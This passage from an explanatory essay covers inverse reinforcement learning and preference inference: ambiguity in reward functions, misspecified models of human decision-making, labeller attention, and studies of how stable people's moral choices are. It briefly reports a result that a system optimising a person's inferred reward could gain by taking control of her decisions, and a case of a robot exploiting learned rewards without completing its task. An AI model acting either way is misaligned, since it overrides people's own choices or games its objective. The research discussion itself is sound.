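Suppose a commuter chooses each morning between the train and a bus ride followed by a walk. In account A of her preferences, she mildly prefers the train. In account B, she loves the bus ride but hates the walk. Both accounts rate the train one point higher overall, so under the usual logit formula both predict that she takes it 73% of the time. Observing more ordinary mornings could not show which account is right, because the walk always follows the bus ride.

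Now the bus company extends the route to her office door. Account A still favours the train, by 2 points to 1, but account B favours the bus, by 10 to 2. The accounts now disagree because B credits the 9 extra points to the bus ride itself. If the learner had credited them to arriving at the old stop, they would have disappeared along with the stop. Rawat and Rust make the same point more generally: reward functions that are equivalent in one environment can predict different behaviour in another.

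*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit even infinite data, whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons between courses of action. How much this matters depends on how the reward function will be used. An app that recommends routes on the existing network can use either account of Anna's tastes, but a bus company needs the right one to know whether she would use the longer route.

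One way to deal with shaping is to learn the function Φ separately and then discard it. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged "ant". After the researchers disabled two of its legs, an ant trained by imitation failed completely, but a reward function learned with Φ separated out let the ant develop a new way of crawling. The mathematical guarantee for this method holds only if rewards depend on the situation alone and the outcome of each action is certain. Rawat and Rust consider these conditions rare in economic life.

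### Preferences or beliefs?

Economists who study choices over time face a further ambiguity, because people act on what they believe as well as what they want. Suppose a person loses 1 point from the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella. Clara thinks the chance of rain is 10% and would lose 20 points by getting wet. Dina thinks the chance is 50% and would lose only 4 points. Each expects to lose 2 points without an umbrella, so both carry one. If a reliable forecast then puts the chance at 10%, Clara still takes her umbrella, but Dina leaves hers at home because she now expects to lose only 0.4 points without it.

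Rawat and Rust explain why more data of the same kind would not help. Suppose a person faces ten kinds of situation, with two actions available in each. Her behaviour is described by the probability of choosing the first action in each situation, which makes ten numbers. Explaining it takes 20 rewards, a discount factor and her beliefs about where each action leads, which amount to 180 numbers if every action could lead to any of the ten situations. More data would give better estimates of the ten probabilities, but even exact values could not determine the 201 numbers in the explanation.

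Researchers usually solve this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate the beliefs from records of what happened. But if it really rains on 10% of days, a researcher making this assumption would conclude from Dina's umbrella that she loses more than 10 points by getting wet, when she loses 4. Rawat and Rust call the assumption strong and possibly dubious.

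Researchers can sometimes do the reverse and infer beliefs from known preferences. Anderson and colleagues studied where professional tennis players aim their serves. They assumed that servers want only to win the game, and used the players' choices to estimate their beliefs about each type of serve. They argue that distorted beliefs make the players serve less well than they could. The method is convincing in tennis because hardly anyone doubts that players want to win.

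Even when economists know a person's beliefs and discount factor, they need to fix some of the rewards in advance. They often assume that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation. In a study of people who read serialised fiction, for example, Lee and colleagues set the value of giving up on a story to zero. In Anna's case, knowing that she is neutral about the walk would rule out account B. But if she hates the walk, a researcher who assumes that she doesn't mind it will fit her behaviour perfectly and then wrongly predict that she will ignore the new bus route.

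A model can reproduce a person's behaviour exactly and still misrepresent her preferences. Rawat and Rust mention a simple method that always produces an exact fit, which is to set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. The resulting model counts everything she does for the sake of the future as something she enjoys now. If she visits the dentist regularly to protect her teeth, for example, the model represents her as enjoying the visits.

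These assumptions can still work well in practice. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which a model fitted only to the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave under a new policy. They also cite proofs that some predictions about new policies are the same under every reward function that fits the data. Successful predictions like these are good evidence that a model has separated tastes from circumstances, but they can't rule out a reversed planner with reversed rewards, which would have made the same predictions.

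### Watching people in different environments

In the bus example, an obvious remedy is to watch what Anna does after the route changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two suitably different environments are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. They assume that the person follows the standard planner in both environments and that her rewards stay the same. If either assumption is false, there may be no reward function that fits both sets of behaviour, which would at least alert the researcher to a problem.

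Differences in patience can also help tell the two accounts apart. If Anna had a discount factor of 0.5, the dreaded walk would count for less when she chose. The bus would then be worth 10 − 5 = 5 points in account B, more than the train, while account A would still favour the train. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) gives the exact condition under which the behaviour of two people who differ only in patience reveals the reward function they share. In practice, it may be hard to find two people with exactly the same tastes.

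The researcher also has to know how patient each person is. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that two reward functions can produce the same behaviour under one way of discounting the future and different behaviour under another. A researcher who is wrong about Anna's patience may therefore reject the correct account of her tastes.

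Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can design the environments in which a person acts, such as the layout of a maze. If the experimenter has complete freedom and the person always acts optimally, a small number of environments is enough to remove all but the trivial ambiguity about the person's rewards. Experimenters have less freedom to design the circumstances in which people choose careers or marry. Also, when data are limited, using two environments that barely differ can leave large errors in the estimated rewards.

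None of this helps when the planner is unknown. Someone who likes coffee but always picks what she likes least will behave exactly like an ordinary tea-lover in every environment, because the two reversals cancel out. This is why Mindermann and Armstrong consider their problem worse than the older ones.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

People infer one another's preferences all the time and often agree, although they face the same theoretical problem. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond both observation and simplicity. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as acting reasonably. One might be that people seldom choose the worst option when the choice is easy and the stakes are clear, which would be enough to settle that Anna likes tea better than coffee. The problem resembles David Hume's point that facts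 about what is do not imply what ought to be without some further premise.

Even the standard methods differ in what they count as a mistake. Economists attribute the cyclist's occasional trips over the hill to passing influences on what she wants, while Bayesian IRL, as Rawat and Rust explain, treats them as failures to pick the best route. For a single choice like hers, both views give the same estimated rewards. But an app built on the economists' view would let her ride over the hill when she felt like it, while one built on the Bayesian IRL view would send her along the flat road every day.

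Looking at how someone reaches a decision may help reveal their preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. Perhaps she wants his money and thinks she has the better cards. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and his confident manner has convinced her that he will win. She makes the same move in both cases but reasons differently. If she were a computer program that estimated her chances from the cards and stayed in when they were good, we would conclude that she wanted money. To draw that conclusion, we would have to know what the parts of the program stand for, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain so clearly.

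A much easier method is to ask. Anna can say that she likes tea, and whether she would take the bus if it stopped at her office. One answer about the bus could reveal what years of watching her commute could not. But an answer is also behaviour, and a sufficiently perverse planner could make a coffee-lover say "tea". Anyone who relies on her answers has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind.

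This is a modest assumption for ordinary questions about drinks and buses, and refusing to make it would rule out most human conversation. Mindermann and Armstrong are more worried about asking people which of their own choices are irrational. They cite evidence that people have blind spots about their own biases, and that the order of the questions can change how people describe their values. They also describe a study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

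Judgements about mistakes also determine whether a system is helping someone or manipulating her. If an advert persuades Anna to buy a juicer, a naive system will infer that she likes juicers. In another appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong suggest keeping her reward function fixed and asking whether the advert led her to act badly by its standards. But they also show that a system that models Anna as irrational and optimises only her reward function can do better by taking control of her decisions, because their framework attaches no value to letting her make her own mistakes.

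### Learning from tasks with known rewards

Another approach is to learn how behaviour relates to rewards from examples where both are known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) collect many tasks and record a demonstrator's behaviour in each, along with the true rewards for a sample of situations. They train one neural network to summarise the behaviour and another to predict the reward of any situation from that summary. The two networks can then predict the rewards of a new task from behaviour on it, without anyone specifying a planner.

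Schwarzer and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks with 100 demonstrations each. In one experiment, the task was to pick up an object and move it to a target, but the demonstrator only gestured towards the target and never touched the object. They trained a robot on the inferred rewards and scored it from 0 (no closer to the goal than at the start) to 1 (at the goal). This robot scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Three methods that learn by imitating the demonstrator scored zero or less.

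In another experiment, where the arm only had to reach a goal, some demonstrators moved to a point away from it, in the most extreme case to its mirror image. This resembles Anna taking tea because she likes coffee. The system still inferred rewards that led to nearly optimal performance, because it had learned from the training data how the demonstrators went wrong. It did worse when the demonstrations were too noisy to identify the goal, as any method would.

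The researchers also prove that, with unlimited data and a good enough network, the inferred rewards approach the best estimate the behaviour allows. If half the tea-takers in the training data liked tea and half liked coffee, this estimate would give both drinks the same reward. The proof assumes that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. The rewarded examples also have to cover the situations the robot will later explore. When they didn't, the system sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without completing the task.

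So this method replaces assumptions about the planner with assumptions about the examples. In a simulation, the researchers set the true rewards. With people, they could set tasks that pay points or money, but they would have to assume that the participants were trying to earn them. They would also have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when choosing a job or a place to live as they do in these tasks.

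## How much does a wrong model of human decision-making distort the result?

No model of human decision-making matches a real person exactly. If even a small mismatch could produce a large error in the inferred rewards, better psychology would not make preference learning reliable. But a rough model may be good enough if the error in the rewards shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Researchers have proved theorems that seem to support each view.

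### The doughnut and the salad

People often plan one thing and do another when temptation is near. A common model of this is hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by (1 + delay) to get its present value. Suppose Ella gets a reward of 10 from a doughnut and 15 from a salad. The doughnut shop is two minutes away, and the café that sells salads is a minute further along the same road.

| | Doughnut | Salad |
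|---|---|---|
| Setting out | 10 / (1 + 2) = 3.33 | 15 / (1 + 3) = 3.75 |
| At the shop door | 10 / (1 + 0) = 10 | 15 / (1 + 1) = 7.5 |

Ella sets out for a salad but ends up with a doughnut. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes exponential discounting, where each minute of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. Walking two minutes closer to both foods therefore raises their values in the same proportion and cannot reverse Ella's preference between them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* notes that no other form of discounting has this property.

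Suppose a learner sees only what Ella does at the door. With a difference of 2.5, the usual logit formula predicts that she will buy the doughnut 92% of the time. A learner that assumes consistent planning and ignores the one-minute delay will conclude that a doughnut is worth 2.5 more to her than a salad, when it is actually worth 5 less.

A learner that knows how Ella discounts will conclude only that the doughnut's reward minus half the salad's is 2.5. Rewards of 10 for the doughnut and 15 for the salad fit, but so do 4 and 3. The learner also needs to see choices she makes from further away. If she sometimes orders lunch as she sets out, the formula predicts that she will choose the salad 60% of the time, and only rewards of 10 and 15 fit both sets of choices. If the learner assumes instead that Ella is a consistent planner, no rewards fit both sets, because a consistent planner would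 favour the same lunch at both moments.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that infers whether a person is time-inconsistent instead of assuming it in advance. It considers many combinations of rewards, beliefs, discounting and random error, and weights each by how well it explains the person's route around a small simulated town. In one test, the person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A learner that assumed no time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café visit to random error. The new learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. That is only slightly better than even, which seems about right after three meals, and it rises if the learner's initial assumptions favour fewer random errors.

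Evans and colleagues also modelled people who foresee their own weakness and take a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. The researchers gave 120 people evidence that the walker preferred the café, then showed them both kinds of route. The participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation for the walker's route.

The learner depends on a judgement about what counts as a mistake. It treats the undiscounted rewards as Ella's preferences, but someone could argue that she knows best what she wants when she is standing at the door.

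### Errors that leave the ranking intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about the planner are harmless. In their analysis, the learner has unlimited data and finds rewards under which its assumed planner would behave exactly as the person does. A mistake is harmless if these rewards imply the same best course of action as the true ones or, by a stricter standard, the same ranking of all courses of action.

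| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best course of action right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even if the assumption is true |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

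The last two planners both use the usual logit formula, but the Boltzmann-rational planner calculates each action's value by assuming that later actions will be optimal, while the maximum-entropy planner accounts for randomness in those later actions.

A wrong noise level is harmless because it scales every gap between rewards by the same factor. The weaker standard allows much more error. Suppose Anna likes tea best, then juice, then coffee, but often overlooks the juice at the back of the fridge. She takes tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and juice 10%. A learner with the Boltzmann-rational planner will correctly infer that she likes tea best but wrongly rank coffee above juice, which matters when there is no tea. With Ella, the learner fails even the weaker standard, because at the door she usually takes the option with the lower reward.

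Skalse and Abate also proved that the standard planners guarantee neither kind of agreement if the learner has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about where actions lead. They presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct results and left the question for later work.

### Small errors with large effects

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 they rank all courses of action identically, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at 0.5 they are roughly unrelated. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, there is no guarantee that the distance between the learned and true reward functions will be below 0.5.

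A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a wrong choice when the inferred rewards are carried over to a different model of the person. Anna's true rewards for her commute are 2 for the train, 1 for the bus ride and 0 for the walk after it. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 cannot distinguish these from rewards of 2 for the train, 181 for the bus ride and −200 for the walk, because 181 − 0.9 × 200 is also 1. If her real factor is 0.89, the second set of rewards gives the bus trip a value of 181 − 0.89 × 200 = 3. A planner that combined these rewards with her real factor would send her by bus, although she prefers the train. An app that used 0.9 both to learn and to plan would still pick the train.

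Mistakes about an action's consequences have a similar effect. Suppose the dish of the day is equally likely to be hot or mild. Someone who values both at 1 will order it as often as someone who values hot at 21 and mild at −19, since the average is 1 either way. If the dish is actually hot only 40% of the time, the second person's average is −3.

Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.01 would be a good result. They also prove that no continuous planner, including both noisy ones above, is safe against small errors in the observed behaviour. If tea scores 0.01 above coffee, Anna takes it 50.25% of the time, and if it scores 0.01 below, she takes it 49.75% of the time, so opposite rankings change her behaviour by only half a percentage point. Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, because large rewards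 can almost cancel out, as the 181 and the −200 do.

These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. Hardly anyone feels so strongly about a bus ride, and a learner that favoured moderate rewards would never infer such a strong preference. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the results, if the person's true rewards fit the restriction. Their measure also counts swapping two nearly equal drinks as a complete reversal, although the swap would make almost no difference to Anna. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they provide little information about how often large errors happen.

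### When a better model gives better rewards

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) contains results of both kinds. It describes the reward function by a set of parameters, such as the weight on each metre of climb, and measures the error in the inferred rewards by the squared distance between the true parameters and the inferred ones. It measures the error in the assumed planner by its divergence from the person's behaviour, which is the average extra logarithmic loss from predicting her behaviour with that planner instead of the true one.

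Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any record of behaviour and any assumed model of how people choose actions, they construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, and who took her most likely action every time in the record. The squared error in the reward parameters inferred for her is still more than half the largest possible, so it can be arbitrarily large if the parameters are unbounded. The construction adds narrow spikes of probability at exactly the recorded actions. These spikes barely change her overall behaviour, but every action in the data falls on one. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, because her quirks would have to match the actions the researcher happened to record.

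Their positive result has two conditions:

1. Under the true planner, exactly one set of reward parameters fits the record best.
2. Under both planners, the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters. Plotted against them, it curves downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some constant *c* above zero.

Then, averaged over possible records,

squared error in rewards ≤ (2 / *c*) × divergence

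where the divergence is taken at the true rewards and averaged over the situations the person actually meets. Roughly, the second condition means that once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will not turn her towards vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

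The guarantee can be weak in practice. For one choice between two options whose scores differ by at most 3, the logit formula satisfies the second condition with *c* at about 0.045. Even a very good fit, with a divergence of 0.01, then guarantees only that the typical error is below about 0.67. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the divergence lowers this limit by only about 30%. Ella's case involves a large model error, since a planner with her rewards and no discounting would buy the doughnut less than 1% of the time, and she buys it 92% of the time.

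The first condition explains much of the apparent conflict with Skalse and Abate. Their argument about discounting depends on there being two different accounts of Anna's tastes that fit her commute equally well. Hong and colleagues assume this never happens, though they call the assumption "rather strong" and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate reply that most real cases violate the assumption, and that two reward functions can be close in squared distance and still rank everything in opposite orders.

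Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in simulated grids, where the demonstrator underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too much about the near future. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some simulated pilots misjudged the engine's power and others had not finished learning to fly. The error in the inferred rewards stayed small when the assumed model differed only slightly from the demonstrator's actual behaviour. Ten people then played the landing game, and often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The inferred rewards steadily improved as the researchers moved the assumed planner from near-optimal play towards a model of how these people played.

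This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, which leaves little room for the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's results. People's career preferences have many more dimensions.

### Learning the bias from data

Because the assumed planner matters so much, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn it from demonstrations of many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say the method learns the planner and the rewards in two separate steps, and report that it had significant practical problems. The more successful robot experiments by Schwarzer and colleagues in 2025 relied on training tasks where the true rewards were known.

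A bias that the learner does know about can be useful. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, reports simulations in which irrational behaviour sometimes made rewards harder to infer and sometimes made them easier to infer than an optimal expert's behaviour did. For example, if a perfectly patient person who values the doughnut at 10 walks past the doughnut shop to the café, we learn only that she values the salad at more than 10. Leaving random error aside, we learn more from Ella's change of mind. She set out for the café, so the salad must be worth more than 13.3, and she gave in at the door, so it must be worth less than 20.

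In the same simulations, ignoring people's biases and modelling everyone as a Boltzmann-rational planner harmed the learner's reward estimates far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a poor reward nearby because a better one is too many steps away for her to notice. A learner that assumes she saw both will infer that the nearby reward is almost as good.

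### Limited attention

Planning ahead plays no part when someone compares two chatbot answers, but the assumed planner can still be wrong. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers labellers who do not examine every pair equally closely. In this model,

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (true value of A − true value of B)

The default covers influences unrelated to quality, such as a tendency to pick whichever answer comes first. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where the default is zero and attention is the same for every pair. If attention varies between pairs, an even split between two answers can mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better and hardly anyone noticed.

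Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if most people are right about every pair. Suppose that answer A is the best but long, so labellers skim it, while B and C are short and easy to compare:

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| B and C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |

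With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives C a score of 0, A about 0.52 and B about 0.63. B scores higher than A because it clearly beats C. Collecting more labels would not change these scores. These numbers are an instance of Xing's general example.

Counting majorities would give the right order here, but no method works in general. Xing proves that if defaults can take any value, every set of rewards fits the comparisons, because a suitable default can make up any difference. For instance, B and C might be equally good, with B's layout explaining the whole 73%. Without defaults, the majorities show which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much.

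Some of these distortions can be detected in the comparison data. A single score per answer can fit the log-odds only if they add up to zero around every loop. Here, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 1, so no set of scores fits. But a consistent preference for concise or familiar-looking answers passes this test, and the reward model will learn it as if it were quality.

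Xing looked for loops, or cyclic preferences, in 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). A single score per model cannot explain loops beyond sampling noise. But the misfit was tiny, at 0.0034 bits per vote, and the evidence weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. Pooling different people and prompts could also create loops, so the result does not show that attention was the cause.

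Low attention also makes labels less informative. Telling whether an answer is better or worse by a given amount, with at most a 5% chance of error, takes at least 324 labels when attention multiplied by that amount is 0.1. If attention falls to a tenth of its level and the amount stays the same, the minimum rises a hundredfold. At zero attention, no number of labels is enough. A near-even vote may therefore come from options that differ greatly, which weakens the earlier point that confusing two near-equal options does little harm.

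Response times may help show how close a choice was. Xing reanalysed an experiment where 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. The time taken for a single choice gave a little information about the size of the gap, while the choice itself gave almost none. However, judging angles is much simpler than judging advice, where a slow answer could also come from someone reading carefully.

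### People who are still learning

A new subscriber to a film service may try horror and comedy before she discovers that she likes thrillers best. Her early choices are poor evidence of her tastes, even if she chooses sensibly given what she knows. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what she likes.

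They first assume only that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average gap between her rewards and those from always choosing the best option shrinks to zero. The observer can then find her favourite simply by guessing each time that her most recent choice was the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than her own. But the observer may never learn the rest of her ranking. If she watches nothing but thrillers, she may dislike everything else or enjoy all genres equally, and observing her for longer will not show which.

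The prospects improve if she keeps choosing other genres, with probabilities that follow the Boltzmann rule for her current estimates of how much she likes each one. As those estimates approach the truth, the observer can infer her preferences from how often she chooses each genre. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if her accumulated error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. The observer has to know how noisy her choices are, and she has to try every genre at least once. The bound on the observer's error is weaker when she rarely chooses some genres. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that the Boltzmann rule is not a realistic account of limited human reasoning, since following it perfectly requires knowing exactly how good each option is.

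### Which errors more data removes

More observations reduce errors that average out. They do not reduce an error that appears in the same direction every time.

| Source of error | Does more of the same data remove it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation in choices | Yes | |
| Early choices by someone still learning | Yes for her favourite, but for the rest only if she keeps trying alternatives | Asking about the alternatives |
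| A bias missing from the planner | No | Modelling the bias and watching choices where its effect differs |
| Wrong discount factor or beliefs about outcomes | No | Measuring them separately and ruling out implausible rewards |
| Uneven attention | No | More time for hard comparisons, response times |
| A steady liking for some irrelevant feature | No | Comparing answers that differ only in that feature |

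In the doughnut example, a learner that assumes consistent planning and is given 100 choices made at the door will estimate that the doughnut is better by 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.4. With 10,000 choices, the standard error falls to 0.04, but the estimate is still 2.5. A learner that correctly models Ella's discounting, and is given 100 choices made at the door and 100 orders placed in advance, will estimate that the salad is better by 5, with a standard error of about 1.3.

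## Do people give the same answer when asked again?

Averaging removes random error from people's choices only if the preferences behind them stay the same. Researchers test whether they do by asking the same people the same question again minutes, days or years later. How stable preferences seem depends on the topic and on how researchers measure stability.

### Counting changed answers

Suppose a man picks tea over coffee 90% of the time and coffee the other 10%. If a researcher asks him twice, his answers will differ 18% of the time, because he may say tea and then coffee (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) or coffee and then tea (another 0.09). In general, if someone picks an option with probability p, two answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest, at 50%, when both options are equally likely. Some researchers report how often people depart from their usual answer and others report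 how often two answers differ, so 10% in one paper and 18% in another may describe the same behaviour.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts some wavering even when preferences are fixed, so neither figure shows that the man has changed. A learner that uses the model needs this wavering to estimate how strong his preference is. If he never wavered, it could learn only that he ranks tea above coffee. Answers that agree less and less as the time between them grows would be a sign that the preference itself is changing, because a fixed preference does not explain that pattern.

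Converting one figure into the other is harder for a group, because the result depends on how much people differ in consistency. If people depart from their usual answers 20% of the time on average, their repeated answers will disagree between 20% and 32% of the time. The figure is 20% if two-fifths of them choose between two answers at random and the rest always give their usual answer, and 32% if everyone departs from their usual answer equally often.

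Researchers also have to work out what someone's usual answer is, and they take it to be the one she gave more often. This makes people who answer only a few times look more consistent than they are. Someone who answered a question six times by tossing a coin would seem, on average, to give her usual answer 66% of the time.

Psychologists often measure consistency by the correlation between people's first and second answers (test–retest reliability). This correlation is high when people who scored above others the first time do so again, so it depends on how much people differ. If everyone gives the same answer apart from a random slip 1% of the time, 98% of repeated pairs will match, but the correlation will be zero. A low correlation therefore doesn't always mean that people often change their answers.

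### Choosing between kidney patients

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients, three easy and three hard, came up in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

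In one hard case from the second study, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants, while patient B would gain 20 years and had one. But B had waited seven years for a transplant, compared with five for A, and would be able to work 30 hours a week afterwards, compared with 10 for A. About 63% of answers favoured A.

In the second study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the hard pairs. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. The first study described patients by four features instead of five. Its participants gave their usual answer 90% to 95% of the time on the supposedly hard pairs, but only one of those pairs really divided people.

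Accidental clicks explain little of this inconsistency. In the second study, participants saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause either, since people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one hard pair). The number of details to compare can't fully explain it, because the patients in one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as they did in the hard pairs.

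Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much priority that person gave to each patient. The gap between the two patients' priorities mattered most to whether people changed their answer, and they did so more often when the gap was small. A random-choice model predicts this. The test is slightly circular, because giving different answers to a repeated pair also makes the estimated gap smaller.

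In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues avoided that problem by estimating priorities from the other pairs, and found the same pattern in a much larger sample. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. The patients in this study differed on up to eight features, including their children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. On the least stable pair, two answers from the same person would therefore disagree roughly 20% to 32% of the time.

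Most of the people who started are missing from these results. If those who dropped out were less consistent in their answers than those who stayed, the true figures are higher.

### Changes of mind or noise?

When a person's answer changes, a system that learns from her should follow the new answer if she has reconsidered what makes a patient deserving, but ignore it if she was tired. Both teams looked for changes of mind by fitting a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session and comparing the models.

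In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients. Models based on so few choices are imprecise, so the researchers also simulated people who always applied one fixed rule. Models of the same simulated person agreed 88.6% of the time, so imprecise fitting could explain more than half of the disagreement between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining nine percentage points as evidence that people changed how they decided. But a real person with constant priorities who wavered on close calls would also produce models that differed from session to session. A better comparison would be with simulated people who wavered as much as the participants did.

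Models of two different people agreed 73.4% of the time, only about six percentage points less often than two models of the same person. This small gap may exaggerate how much each person's answers vary, because the models used to compare a person with herself were less precise. Each was based on only one session, while the models used to compare different people were based on all of each person's sessions.

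Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of real change, because they looked at the time between sessions. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models from them agreed, after correcting for chance agreement. If preferences were fixed and the noise were random, models from sessions a week apart should agree as well as models from sessions two days apart. So something did change, although the correlation with time was weak (−0.12).

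Keswani and colleagues divided the participants by whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median. People with stable answers relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. The researchers suggest that these participants may have grown tired and started taking shortcuts, or may have worked out what they really cared about. A system should ignore their later choices in the first case and prefer them in the second, but the choices would look the same in both.

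Another 153 people had both unstable answers and unstable models. The weights they gave to the features seemed to shift a great deal, and Keswani and colleagues report that the shift grew steadily over the sessions. However, they measured the shift by adding up squared changes, and such a total can never fall. Random answers alone would make it grow, fastest for the people who wavered most.

Instability also made people harder to predict. With a separate model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for those who were stable in both. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because the noise ceiling (the highest accuracy any model could reach) is lower for people who waver more.

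For the least stable group, errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since training, as they would if preferences were drifting. The increase was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions. But when the researchers trained on the first session, the error rate at the start of testing was already about ten points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group, and the gap then widened by only a few points. Over a week or so, noise seems to have been a bigger problem than drift.

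The pooled model, which used everyone's answers, had a higher error rate for every group than models based on each person's own answers, though it was also a different kind of model. This was true even for the people whose answers were least stable, so their answers evidently still reflected some of their individual priorities.

Repeating a question within a session could help separate noise from changes of mind, because few people revise their values in 22 minutes, the average session length. The larger study included such repeats, but its stability scores combine them with repeats from different days. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why someone's answers changed, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

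### Did people have reasons for changing?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. Participants used a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it". About a week later, they rated the same dilemmas again, with new names for the characters.

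Nearly half of the ratings changed. Most changes were small, but between 8% and 20% of people (14% on average), depending on the dilemma, moved from one side of the scale to the other. These figures compare two answers, so they correspond to the 18% in the tea example, not the 10%. They leave out people who moved to or from the midpoint, about 11% on average.

A third round, with 241 of the same people, tested whether people had reasons for changing their judgements. Those who had changed their judgement between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again, whereas a considered change should last. Scores on three tests of reflectiveness and open-mindedness hardly predicted who would change, although people with these traits should revise their views more often. The 16% of participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted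 for only about a fifth of the moves from one side to the other.

The self-reports could miss some cases because people may forget or fail to notice why they changed an answer. The first test gives stronger evidence, because someone who finds a dilemma nearly balanced will keep crossing the midpoint, while someone convinced by an argument should cross it once.

### Voters without opinions?

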